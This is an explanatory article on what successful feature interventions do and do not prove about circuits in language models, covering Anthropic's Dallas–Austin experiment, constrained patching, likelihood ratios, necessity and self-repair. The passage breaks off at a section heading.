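# What a Successful Feature Intervention Does and Does Not Prove About a Circuit

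## What is a feature intervention, and when does it count as a success?

In a feature intervention, a researcher changes the activity of a feature, one of a language model's internal components, while the model processes a text, and records how the rest of the computation and the model's answer change. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs, use interventions to test circuits, which are diagrams of the steps they think a model goes through on a given task. If a circuit is right, suppressing an early step should weaken the later steps that depend on it and leave the others mostly unchanged.

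The intervention often succeeds, and the researchers report that it confirmed the circuit. How much it confirmed depends on what they changed and what they had predicted.

### Layers, features and the replacement model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. These scores are called logits, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities. The model computes the logits through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes the information at each position with many neurons. Both parts add their results to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream, so a late layer can use the output of a much earlier one.

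Most of a model's neurons respond to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. This makes neurons hard to interpret individually, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse dictionary, to re-express the model's activity in a much larger set of units called features. Only a few features are active at any moment. Each corresponds to a direction in the model's activity, and many respond to something a person can recognise, such as mentions of Texas. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it promotes.

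The most relevant kind of dictionary here is the transcoder, which is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic, uses a cross-layer version, in which each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The feature activations at a layer are a = JumpReLU(E·x), where x is the residual stream, E is a trained matrix, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Each active feature adds its activation, multiplied by a fixed output vector, to the reconstructed MLP output. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and having many features active at once.

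Researchers who want to explain a model can replace all of its MLP layers with transcoder features. The result is a replacement model, a stand-in for the original that is easier to interpret.

### The attribution graph as a hypothesis

An attribution graph shows, for a single prompt, how features in the replacement model feed each other and the output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the candidate answers. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight a(s) × w(s→t), the activation of s times the strength of the connection, and all the edges running into t add up to the total input that t receives. The sums work out this neatly only because the researchers freeze the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model. The graph therefore records which information moved between token positions and leaves out why it moved. (The feature-browsing platform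 Neuronpedia now offers a version of the graph with attention nodes, on the small model Qwen3-1.7B.)

Such graphs are far too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them. Their default settings remove about nine nodes in ten and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. They then group the remaining nodes by hand into supernodes, which are sets of features that seem to play the same role on the prompt. They call this process "inherently somewhat subjective". Newer work automates the grouping. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) clusters features by their measured inputs and effects, while *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gives the feature descriptions to another language model to sort.

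Even with careful grouping, the graph describes the replacement model, which is an imperfect copy of the original. With the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of a varied set of prompts. For any single prompt, they can make the outputs match exactly by adding error nodes, which carry whatever the features failed to reconstruct and which nobody can interpret. The correction guarantees this match, though, and the two models may still compute the output in different ways. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, a simple curve that matches a complicated one at a chosen point and may differ from it everywhere else.

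One way to test whether the two models work alike is to disturb them and compare the effects. So researchers intervene in the original model and compare the result with a prediction made from the graph.

### Ways of changing a feature

In *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), an intervention consists of four numbers: the layer, the token position, the index of the feature and the value it should take. The library runs the model with that change and returns the new logits and the new activations of the other features.

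Suppose a feature has activation a and writes along the output vector d. Multiplying its activation by M changes its output by (M − 1)·a·d, and most of the common interventions correspond to different choices of M.

Ablation sets M = 0, so the change is −a·d, which removes exactly what the feature had been adding. Some researchers instead set the feature to its average value over many texts, or to its value on a different prompt (resampling), because zero may be a value the rest of the model rarely receives.

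Negative steering sets the feature to a negative multiple M of its original activation. At M = −2 the change is −3·a·d, three times as large as the change from ablation, so the feature now suppresses whatever it used to promote. Ameisen and colleagues often use negative steering because setting features to zero does not change the output enough. They suspect that they have to overcompensate because their interventions capture only part of the mechanism.

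Amplification uses an M above 1. Injection switches on a feature that was inactive on the prompt, often at a level well above the feature's typical activation. A swap suppresses one concept and injects another in its place.

Researchers then measure the effects inside the model and at its output. Inside the model, they express the activation of every other supernode as a percentage of its value before the change. At the output, they measure the probabilities of possible next tokens, or the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen alternative. The output effects are stronger evidence, because the way Anthropic's researchers apply their changes guarantees some of the expected internal effects.

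### The Dallas prompt

The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*. The researchers present it as one of their successes. They used a transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continues with "Austin" with 98 percent probability.

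A person would reach the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the ending of a similar sentence in training.

Lindsey and colleagues grouped the main features in the attribution graph into six supernodes. Three of them, "Dallas", "state" and "capital", respond to words in the prompt. A fourth, "Texas", contains features that respond to various Texas-related contexts but aren't specifically about Dallas or Austin. Of the last two, "say a capital" promotes the names of capital cities in general as outputs, and "say Austin" promotes that one name. In the graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas" with some help from "state", while "capital" separately activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then jointly promote the answer Austin, partly through a direct connection to the output and partly through "say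 Austin". Another edge runs directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin", bypassing "Texas", so on their account the two-step route exists alongside a shortcut.

The researchers next suppressed supernodes one at a time in the original model, setting each to −2 times its normal activation. The graph implies that suppressing "Dallas" should reduce "Texas" and "say Austin" but not "say a capital", which gets its input from elsewhere. According to the figures in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, "Texas" and "say Austin" fell to 0 percent of their normal activation, while the other three supernodes stayed between 88 and 100 percent. The answer changed to other state capitals, with Albany at 34 percent and Sacramento at 33 percent. The model seems to have kept the information that it should name a capital but lost the information about which state.

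When the researchers suppressed "capital", the activation of "say a capital" and "say Austin" fell, while "Texas" stayed largely as it was. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with words that were not capitals. In one of the five experiments, Austin remained the model's top answer at 91 percent, even though another supernode had dropped to 41 percent of its normal activation. In the other four, Austin received 6 percent or less.

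The swap is a more demanding test than suppression, because the model must give a particular new answer, not just stop giving the old one. If the model really passes through a Texas step, then substituting another state at that step should produce that state's capital. To find features for another state, Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The resulting graph had the same shape, with "California" in place of "Texas" and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and injected the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still contained the word "Dallas". Four further swaps worked in the same way.

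| Place in the prompt that supplied the features | Features injected | Injection strength | Top answer on the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

The three swaps at the bottom needed an injection four times as strong as the two at the top. None of the three involves a US state, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that non-state features may fit less naturally into a circuit that the prompt had set up for a state.

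### What the word "success" covers

In these experiments, an intervention succeeds when the changes go in the direction the graph implies: downstream supernodes become less active, those on other paths stay roughly the same, and the answer changes in a way that makes sense. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before measuring any effects, so the tests could have failed. Suppressing "Dallas" might also have weakened "say a capital", or the California swap might have produced "Houston".

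An attribution graph has a number on every edge and in principle supports much finer predictions than the direction of an effect, but Ameisen and colleagues say they typically change whole supernodes and check only the direction. The graph gave no particular reason to expect Albany and Sacramento to come out almost level, but the experiment could count as a success without that prediction. One example in Ameisen and colleagues' own paper fits only loosely. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths, one for the last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 in 59 should give 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. The researchers advise taking such numerology "with a grain of salt" and describe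 the results as largely consistent with the graph.

Other groups have repeated the capitals experiment on open models, using different standards for success. Patel and colleagues ran 100 questions of this type on Google's Gemma-2-2B, half about US states and half about countries. Their software found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. Setting the supernode to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling it raised that probability. They called the supernode causally important on this basis, without requiring the answer itself to change.

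Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, counted an intervention as a success only if it produced a new answer, and they added a control that the original Dallas experiment lacks. Using the same Gemma model, they took prompts about each of the other 49 states and tried to change the answer to Austin. They succeeded for 38 states with the human-labelled supernodes for the Dallas prompt, and for 40 with supernodes from their own software. Random sets of the same number of features, spread over the same layers, succeeded for none, and features chosen only for their high influence in the graph succeeded for at most 6. The redirection therefore depends on which features are chosen, not just on how much the model is disturbed.

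They counted a pair of states as a success if any of several attempts produced the target capital. For each pair, they tried the city features, the state features, the answer features and every combination of these, and searched for a strength that worked when the default one failed. Changing the answer features can change the output without changing the middle step, so a success by this rule is weaker evidence about the state features than the California swap is. Even with this generous rule, the success rate was 72.8 percent across all 2,450 ordered pairs of states. Some states, including Nevada, Maine and Alaska, hardly ever worked as targets.

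The circuit also appears in a third model family. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora and colleagues, the group behind *ADAG*, traced 50 such questions in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B using MLP neurons rather than a transcoder. They describe the circuitry as very similar to what Anthropic's researchers had found in Claude.

The Dallas result, then, is no fluke of one prompt or one laboratory. In its summary for general readers, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company concludes from the California swap that "the model is using the intermediate step to determine its answer". That sentence is easy to agree with, partly because it can mean several things. A reader who has just watched Austin turn into Sacramento might come away believing any of the following:

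1. Effect: changing the Texas and California features changes the model's answer.
2. Necessity: without the Texas features, on this prompt and with a stated value in their place, the model would not have answered "Austin".
3. Sufficiency: with the California features switched on and the Texas features suppressed, in the setting of this prompt, the model answers "Sacramento".
4. Label: the features that the researchers named "Texas" do represent the state of Texas, and not something that merely tends to occur along with it.
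5. Completeness: the circuit contains everything that contributes to the answer "Austin", including any backup routes.
6. Uniqueness: no different circuit would pass the same tests equally well.

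## How much of the result was guaranteed in advance?

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features fell to 0 percent of their normal activation, as expected from the graph. This may be weaker evidence than it seems that the model goes from Dallas to Texas. A test supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it could have failed, and the way Anthropic's researchers make their changes almost guarantees some effects inside the model.

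### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians measure the support that a result gives to a hypothesis with the likelihood ratio. For a circuit, it is

likelihood ratio = P(result if the circuit is right) ÷ P(result if the circuit is wrong)

The new odds that the circuit is right are the earlier odds multiplied by a ratio, which is the probability of the result if the circuit is right divided by its probability if the circuit is wrong. Suppose a researcher thinks a circuit is as likely to be right as wrong, and then an experiment succeeds. If a right circuit would produce that success 90 percent of the time and a wrong one 30 percent, the ratio is 3, and the researcher's confidence should rise from 50 to 75 percent. If a wrong circuit would produce it 85 percent of the time, the ratio is about 1.06, and the same success should raise confidence only to 51 percent.

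The numerator of the ratio is usually high because researchers derive their predictions from the circuit. The denominator is harder to estimate because a circuit can be wrong in many ways, but a control experiment can provide an estimate for one of them. Birardi and Paulo's random feature sets, for example, show what happens if it doesn't matter which features a researcher changes.

One of Birardi and Paulo's measures, target recovery, shows how much the random-feature baseline matters. It records whether the new answer's logit ever rises above its normal level while the model writes its continuation. They applied it to swaps that had at first lowered the logits of both the old and the new answer. For US state capitals, the target recovered in 92 percent of these swaps with the labelled features and in 29 percent with random ones, a ratio of about 3. When they tried to replicate this on questions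 about which author created a given character, the labelled features again scored 92 percent but random features scored 89 percent, a ratio close to 1. Birardi and Paulo attribute this to the small set of possible authors, which makes it easy for almost any large disturbance to raise the target's logit. After this result, they stopped using target recovery as a main measure of whether their labels were good.

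Redirecting the answer is a much better test than suppressing the old one. Across all pairs of states, the labelled features produced the target capital in 72.8 percent of cases, and random features did so in 0.7 percent. Suppression is very easy to achieve: in three of the four subject areas that Birardi and Paulo studied, random features suppressed the old answer more than the labelled features did. A drop in the probability of "Austin" is therefore weak evidence for the circuit on its own, and the answer that replaces it provides most of the information.

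Random features may also disturb the model by a different amount from the labelled ones. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, addresses this by estimating how much of an effect would come from any disturbance of the same size at the same place. This gives another estimate of the ratio's denominator.

### Why some confirmations are automatic

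Cross-layer features write to many layers, so researchers must choose at which layers to change a feature's contribution. Adding the change at every layer as the model runs can count it twice, since the activity in layer 3 may already reflect the change in layer 2. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They compute the altered MLP outputs once, at the start, and clamp the MLPs to those values up to a chosen intervention layer. After that layer, the MLPs compute freely again. Throughout, the attention patterns stay as they were without the intervention.

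Now take a chain in which feature A activates feature B, B activates feature C, and C promotes the answer. Suppose that B reads its input at the intervention layer, and that the graph gives this input as

input to B = 0.5 × A + 0.4

where 0.4 is the total contribution of everything except A. With A at its normal value of 2, B's input is 1.4. If a researcher sets A to −2, B's input becomes −0.6, which is below the activation threshold, and B switches off.

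Nothing in the original model could have prevented B from dropping to zero. The researcher fixed the attention patterns and every MLP output that B depends on, so only A's term changed in the sum that determines B's activation. That activation is also a reading that the transcoder takes from the residual stream, rather than a part of the original model like a neuron. It would have dropped to zero whether or not the original model used that information, so the likelihood ratio for this result is 1.

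The effect on C is a real test, because the original model's MLPs process the altered residual stream between B and C. Suppose the graph gives C's input as 0.8 × B + 0.3, which is normally 1.42. With B off, the input should fall to 0.3, or 21 percent of normal. But the model's neurons might not respond to the change that switched B off, and C's input would then stay near 1.42. Some other component might also make up for the loss of B.

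Ameisen and colleagues write in an appendix on the nuances of steering that experiments with frozen attention are "nearly forced" to confirm direct interactions between features, and that the effect on B comes "for free". They say their experiments really test the knock-on effects on C and the output. Lindsey and colleagues likewise call effects on the model's output the most important source of validation. They add that effects after the intervention layer can differ from what the graph predicts, either because mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm a direct effect or because a path with several steps may exist in the replacement model but not in the original.

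Clamping can also guarantee that no effect appears. If the intervention layer comes after both B and C, the clamped MLP outputs overwrite some or all of the effect that changing B would have had on C. C may then stay the same even if the model connects B and C strongly.

In the Dallas experiments, the graph has a direct edge from "Dallas" to "Texas", so some or all of the fall in "Texas" activation may have been automatic, depending on the intervention layer. The fall in "say Austin" activation is harder to judge, because those features receive input both through "Texas" and directly from "Dallas". The change of answer from Austin to Albany or Sacramento was not automatic, and neither was the answer "Sacramento" after the California swap.

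Even effects on the output can be too easy to obtain, though, if the intervention is close enough to the output. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model. The task is to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Earlier research had identified "name mover" attention heads, which copy the name into the output, and other heads that feed them. Changing what the name movers write altered the answer as predicted 99.5 percent of the time in a circuit that extra training had made more compact, 98.5 percent in a circuit from the model without that training, and 99.5 percent in the full, unmodified model. Because all three results were nearly perfect, this test could barely distinguish them. Intervening one step earlier, on the heads that feed the name movers, separated them better.

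Researchers can make a test harder to pass by fixing less of the model. Birardi and Paulo let the attention patterns change during their swaps and argue that this makes their positive results stronger evidence. Freezing attention hides one kind of error in a graph, the omission of a feature's influence on where the model attends, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes. If suppressing "Dallas" changed the attention patterns in a way that restored the answer, an experiment with frozen attention would miss it.

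Another option is iterative patching, the default in Hanna and colleagues' *circuit-tracer* library. It recomputes the features within the altered layers, so a change can have knock-on effects there as well. The transcoder does the recomputing, so these effects come from the replacement model, whose resemblance to the original is in doubt. Iterative patching is therefore a less strict test than it sounds. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for validation, partly because repeated encoding and decoding lets errors build up.

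Judging an intervention by the model's output avoids much of this difficulty. Hanna and colleagues did this when they repeated the California swap on Gemma-2-2B with a slightly reworded prompt. They used constrained patching in layers 16 to 21, multiplying the Texas features by −4 and setting the California features to 10 times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44 to 9 percent, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30 percent.

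### Testing every feature instead of a chosen few

In a case study, researchers test the few supernodes they found interesting. Ameisen and colleagues also ran three broader checks, which give some idea of how often a graph's implications hold when nobody has hand-picked them.

Two of the checks use a score called influence. A direct edge captures only one step, so the researchers add up the strengths of all paths from one node to another, however many steps they take. They first convert the edge weights to absolute values and rescale them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix of edges, the influence matrix is

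B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A² covers paths of two steps, A³ paths of three steps, and so on.

In the first check, the researchers ablated every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. A feature's influence on the output in the graph predicted these effects better than its direct edges did, and both predicted them better than its activation did. This suggests that the longer paths in the graph carry information about the original model, which results guaranteed in advance could not show, however many there were.

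The second check tested the graph on pairs of features. On 20 prompts, the researchers ablated every feature in the graph and recorded how the activations of later features changed. They wanted to see how often the original model departs from the graph, for instance because inactive components switch on and dampen the effect. The rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. A value of 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly by size, and 0 that its ranking was no better than chance. In the examples they plotted, few pairs combined a large influence with no effect, or a small influence with a large effect.

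A correlation of 0.72 over every feature is better evidence than a few successful case studies, but it is weaker than it looks. The researchers clamped the layer of the ablated feature and the two layers after it, so the direct effects on target features in those layers were automatic. The correlation pools those pairs with pairs further apart, where effects in the original model could have differed from the graph's predictions. It also ignores direction, because influence has no sign and the researchers took the absolute value of each measured effect. A feature that suppressed another would count as agreement even if the graph showed it activating that feature. And because the correlation compares ranks, it would stay the same if every effect were ten times smaller than the graph implied.

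For the third check, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the replacement model and the original model in the same way and compared the resulting changes layer by layer. They had corrected the replacement model so that the two agreed exactly beforehand, and they froze the attention patterns in both. Some disturbances changed a feature, while others pushed the residual stream in a random direction or in the direction a feature is most sensitive to.

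One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction and 0 means their directions are unrelated. The normalised squared error, which also reflects differences in size, was about 0.4, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the error from predicting no change. Both measures got worse with every further layer. The directions drifted apart gradually, but the errors in size could become "catastrophically" large and were worse for larger transcoders. The researchers suspect the cause is a rescaling step in the original model, which the replacement model holds fixed.

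The knock-on effects that provide a real test tend to appear several layers after the change, where the replacement model is least reliable. It predicts nearby effects best, but many of those follow automatically from the change. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this decline in reliability seems at odds with the success of their case studies.

One explanation is that the test in the case studies is much weaker. The researchers call this validation "very coarse". They change whole supernodes, check only the direction of each effect, and usually report the layer at which the intervention had the largest effect. Ideally, they write, they could predict how changing any feature at any layer would affect any other feature. They conclude that the circuits may be accurate at a very coarse level, with substantial room for improvement at finer levels.

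### Predicting sizes and absences

In the chain from A to C, the graph implied that C would fall to 21 percent of its normal activation. Suppose that if the circuit were wrong, every value from 0 to 100 percent would be equally likely. A researcher who predicts only that C will fall is bound to be right even if the circuit is wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A researcher who predicts a value within 10 points of 21 percent has a one in five chance of being right by luck, so a success could have a ratio of up to 5. The second researcher learns more from the same data because the prediction ruled out more outcomes.

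A predicted absence of change is also informative, because crude damage to a model tends to weaken many things at once. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "Dallas", the supernode "say a capital", which is on a separate path, barely changed. If "say a capital" was free to change, this result is harder to explain away than the fall in "Texas". An absence of change means little by itself, since an intervention that is too weak will leave everything unchanged, but this one changed the answer.

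Lindsey and colleagues made a more specific prediction of this kind about poetry. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". According to the graph, the model had already picked out "rabbit" and "habit" as candidates at the line break, before it wrote the second line. The researchers suppressed the features for those two words and injected a feature for "green", one position at a time. Only the intervention at the line break changed the probability of the final word. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active nowhere else, so there was little to suppress at other positions. The "green" feature is the better test, because the researchers could inject it anywhere and it still had an effect only at the line break.

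Researchers have since tested more of the numbers in attribution graphs. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, used interventions to validate the edge weights of graphs in which each feature describes a whole turn of a conversation. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the pairwise test to FLUX.1 [schnell], a model that generates images. Ablating one feature at a time in the original model had larger effects where the graph showed more influence, across a roughly hundredfold range, but pairs with the same influence could have very different effects. The study scores only correlations, because influence has no units and so doesn't predict the absolute size of an effect.

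Predictions of absolute size seem to hold only for small changes. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the effect of steering a feature with a linear forecast, which is similar to an edge weight. The initial tests moved a score by a quarter of its standard deviation. At five times that distance, the measured effect differed from the forecast by more than half the forecast's size for most pairs. Interventions in circuit studies are often drastic, such as setting a feature to −2 times its activation or injecting another at 8 times its usual strength. Even a graph that describes the undisturbed model perfectly might not predict the size of their effects, so a wrong size does not prove that the circuit is wrong. Smaller interventions would test the predicted sizes more fairly, but they would change the model's answer less often.

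Scoring direction and size separately can also show that a positive result is weak. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) traces circuits in models trained on the gene activity of single cells and compares them with laboratory experiments that turned genes down. Over 282,250 pairs of genes, the circuits gave the right direction 56.4 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Their correlation with the size of the effects was 0.038. With so many pairs, even that correlation is statistically significant, though the study calls it biologically negligible. Because the comparison is with real cells, the weak match may be due to what the models learned about biology and not to the tracing.

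None of this helps if researchers decide after the experiment what counts as a success. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's mechanism needs predictable intervention effects and clear criteria for failure, and that many current claims fall short. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of very small language models, sets numerical pass marks before the analysis so that nobody can quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one. One failure this exposed was in attribution patching, a widely used shortcut for estimating the effects of interventions without running them. Near the end of training, its estimates were negatively correlated with the measured effects.

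## Does it prove that the model needed the component?

In four of the five Dallas experiments, suppressing a supernode cut the probability of "Austin" from 98 percent to 6 percent or less. This doesn't prove that the model needed those features to give its answer. Lindsey and colleagues set the features to −2 times their normal activation, which can make a model lose an answer it would still have given without them.

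### What necessity means

A component is necessary for a behaviour on a given input if the behaviour would not have occurred with a given value in the component's place. This definition is counterfactual because it concerns what would have happened otherwise. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this view of causation to the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis, and argues that interpretability researchers rely on it while ignoring its pitfalls.

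The definition has to name the input because a feature can matter on one prompt and not on another. In 2026, researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread compared two features that both seemed to be about the colour green. One of them mainly fed later features to do with colour codes, so the researchers expected that steering it would change the answer to "What is the hex value of green?" but not the answer to "What is the color of grass?" Negative steering did change the hex answer, from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

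A claim of necessity has to name the component, because a group of features can be necessary even when no single feature in it is. Ameisen and colleagues describe individual features as "partial contributors" to a mechanism, which is why they usually intervene on whole supernodes. Even if the Texas supernode turned out to be necessary, no single feature in it would have to be.

The replacement value matters because the later layers must still receive some number in the component's place, and the experiment tests something different depending on that number. Mueller considers zero a poor choice unless it is the component's default value, as it is for the features of sparse dictionaries, which are off most of the time. An average can be unnatural too. If the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, their average is the centre of the circle, a combination that no input produces.

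### A toy model

Suppose two components, a and b, determine the margin between the correct answer and an alternative:

margin = 3a + 2b − 1

On the prompt of interest, both components equal 1, so the margin is 4. The model ranks the correct answer higher when the margin is above zero.

| Intervention | Margin | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Correct |
| Set a to 0 | 1 | Correct |
| Set b to 0 | 2 | Correct |
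| Set both to 0 | −1 | Alternative |
| Set a to −1 | −2 | Alternative |

With zero as the replacement value, neither component is necessary for the answer on its own, although the pair is. Yet setting a to −1 flips the answer, because it lowers the margin by 6. Half of that drop comes from removing a's normal contribution. The other half is a push towards the alternative that a never gave in the undisturbed model, and it cancels b's contribution. A strong enough push through almost any component will flip the answer. For example, a component that added just 0.1 to a margin of 4 would flip it if set to −40 times its normal value. So a flip under negative steering does not show that the model needed a.

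The result also depends on the prompt and the replacement value. On a second prompt where b is inactive, the margin starts at 2 and zeroing a lowers it to −1, so a is necessary there. If a equals 1 on every prompt, replacing it with its average or its value from another prompt changes nothing, even on the second prompt.

Even setting a component to −1 times its normal activation can have little effect. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from their 18-layer research model, which completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". One supernode, "say _A", promotes an A as the second of these letters. Multiplying its normal activation by −1 barely affected the answer, but multiplying it by −5 had a clear effect. The researchers explain that "say _A" contains only one feature, compared with six in "say D_", and influences the answer only through another supernode. Multiplying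 by −5 changes the activation six times as much as ablation does.

The researchers suspect that they need negative values because their interventions capture only part of a mechanism, and the toy model can also represent this case. If a is the part that the transcoder captured and b is the part it missed, the whole mechanism contributes 5 to the margin, and removing all of it would flip the answer. The mechanism is therefore necessary, even though zeroing the features that the researchers found doesn't change the answer.

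But b could just as well be a separate mechanism that reaches the same answer, in which case the mechanism containing a is not necessary. Changing a produces the same margins under either explanation, so no experiment on a alone can distinguish them, and researchers have to find b.

Both explanations are plausible for the Dallas prompt, because the transcoder makes errors and the model has a shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin". Patel and colleagues did use zero on similar questions, but they didn't require the answer to change, so their result shows only that the intermediate state contributes to the answer, not that the model needs it.

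Negative steering gives better evidence against necessity. In the fifth Dallas experiment, the model still answered "Austin" with 91 percent probability after the researchers suppressed a supernode at −2. The model therefore did not need that supernode on this prompt, unless zeroing it would somehow do more damage than reversing it.

### Backups and self-repair

In the toy model, b stays at 1 whatever happens to a. In a real model, ablating one component often changes what later components do. These changes tend to restore the original answer, an effect researchers call self-repair.

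Wang and colleagues (2022) found an early example of self-repair in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". When the researchers ablated the three name mover heads, which copy this name into the output, other heads, called backup name movers, did much of the copying instead. McGrath and colleagues (2023) saw later layers compensate for ablated ones in Chinchilla 7B and named this the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) then traced part of self-repair to LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream, and part to a few late neurons that normally counteract an earlier head, and do so less when it is ablated. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

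*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect in GPT-2 small more closely. Removing all three name movers lowered the average margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest. To check that the backups were responsible for the repair, the researchers removed the name movers again but held the backups at their normal outputs. The margin then fell by a further 0.57, about half the rise in the backups' contribution, perhaps because other components responded in turn.

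Adding a backup to the toy model shows why this matters. Let c be 0 when a is 1, and let it rise to 1 when a falls to 0:

margin = 3a + 2b + 2.5c − 1

The margin still starts at 4. Zeroing *a* now lowers it only to 3.5, because *c* switches on. Zeroing *c* alone changes nothing, because it was already off. Zeroing both lowers the margin to 1, a fall of 3, though the separate falls add up to only 0.5.

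Component c protects the answer against the loss of a, but a researcher who ablated only c would see no change and might dismiss it as irrelevant. Gong and colleagues prove that, while the rest of the model is intact, a fully dormant backup can match a useless component in its activation, in the output's sensitivity to it and in the effect of ablating it, so even a researcher who measured all three could make this mistake. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.60 at identifying the known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much that effect grew once the name movers were removed scored 0.94.

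The backups were specific to the name movers. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the same ranking scored 0.40, no better than chance. The method worked less well on other mechanisms. Its scores agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the agreement was weak, averaging 0.12 where 1 would be perfect.

An ablation that does have an effect can mislead as well. Zeroing a in the extended toy model lowers the margin by 0.5, although a had been adding 3. The missing 2.5 is the amount of repair:

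repair = measured margin − (normal margin − lost direct contribution)

which here is 3.5 − (4 − 3). *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) uses this calculation on the name task in two families of open models, Pythia and OPT. It divides the repair into the response of backup heads, the effect of the final rescaling step, and a release of copy suppression. Copy suppression is the work of heads that push down whatever token the model is about to predict; once an ablation has weakened the prediction, they have less to push against. Repair remained substantial in both the OPT models shown, one with 125 million parameters and one with 6.7 billion, so it is not a quirk of very small models.

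Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this is not repair at all. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers weakened the signal from these neurons step by step and measured how the contributions of later components changed. A backup that switches on when needed should stay flat at first and then rise. Instead, the contributions followed a straight line:

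contribution = baseline + γ × signal

When γ is negative, a stronger signal makes the component push harder against the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 changed reliably with the signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the combined score for the correct verdicts by 2.1 in the undisturbed model and raised it by 3.9 when the researchers pushed the signal far enough in the opposite direction.

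On this account, a counterweight does the same thing before and after the ablation, which only removes what the counterweight was reacting to. The name task partly fits this account. Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads from the GPT-2 circuit, and the seven that followed the straight line were all counterweights. The backups that Gong and colleagues studied were already contributing 0.57 before anyone removed the name movers, so as a group they were not fully dormant. But Ahmad and colleagues studied only this circuit and true-or-false verdicts at a single token position, which is too little to establish a single explanation for all self-repair.

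The dispute affects how researchers might look for compensating components, since a component that was already opposing the ablated one leaves traces in the intact model, while a dormant backup may not. It doesn't make a single ablation easier to interpret, because the margin falls by less than the ablated component had been contributing, whether later components switch on or reduce their opposition.

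### Causes that single ablations miss

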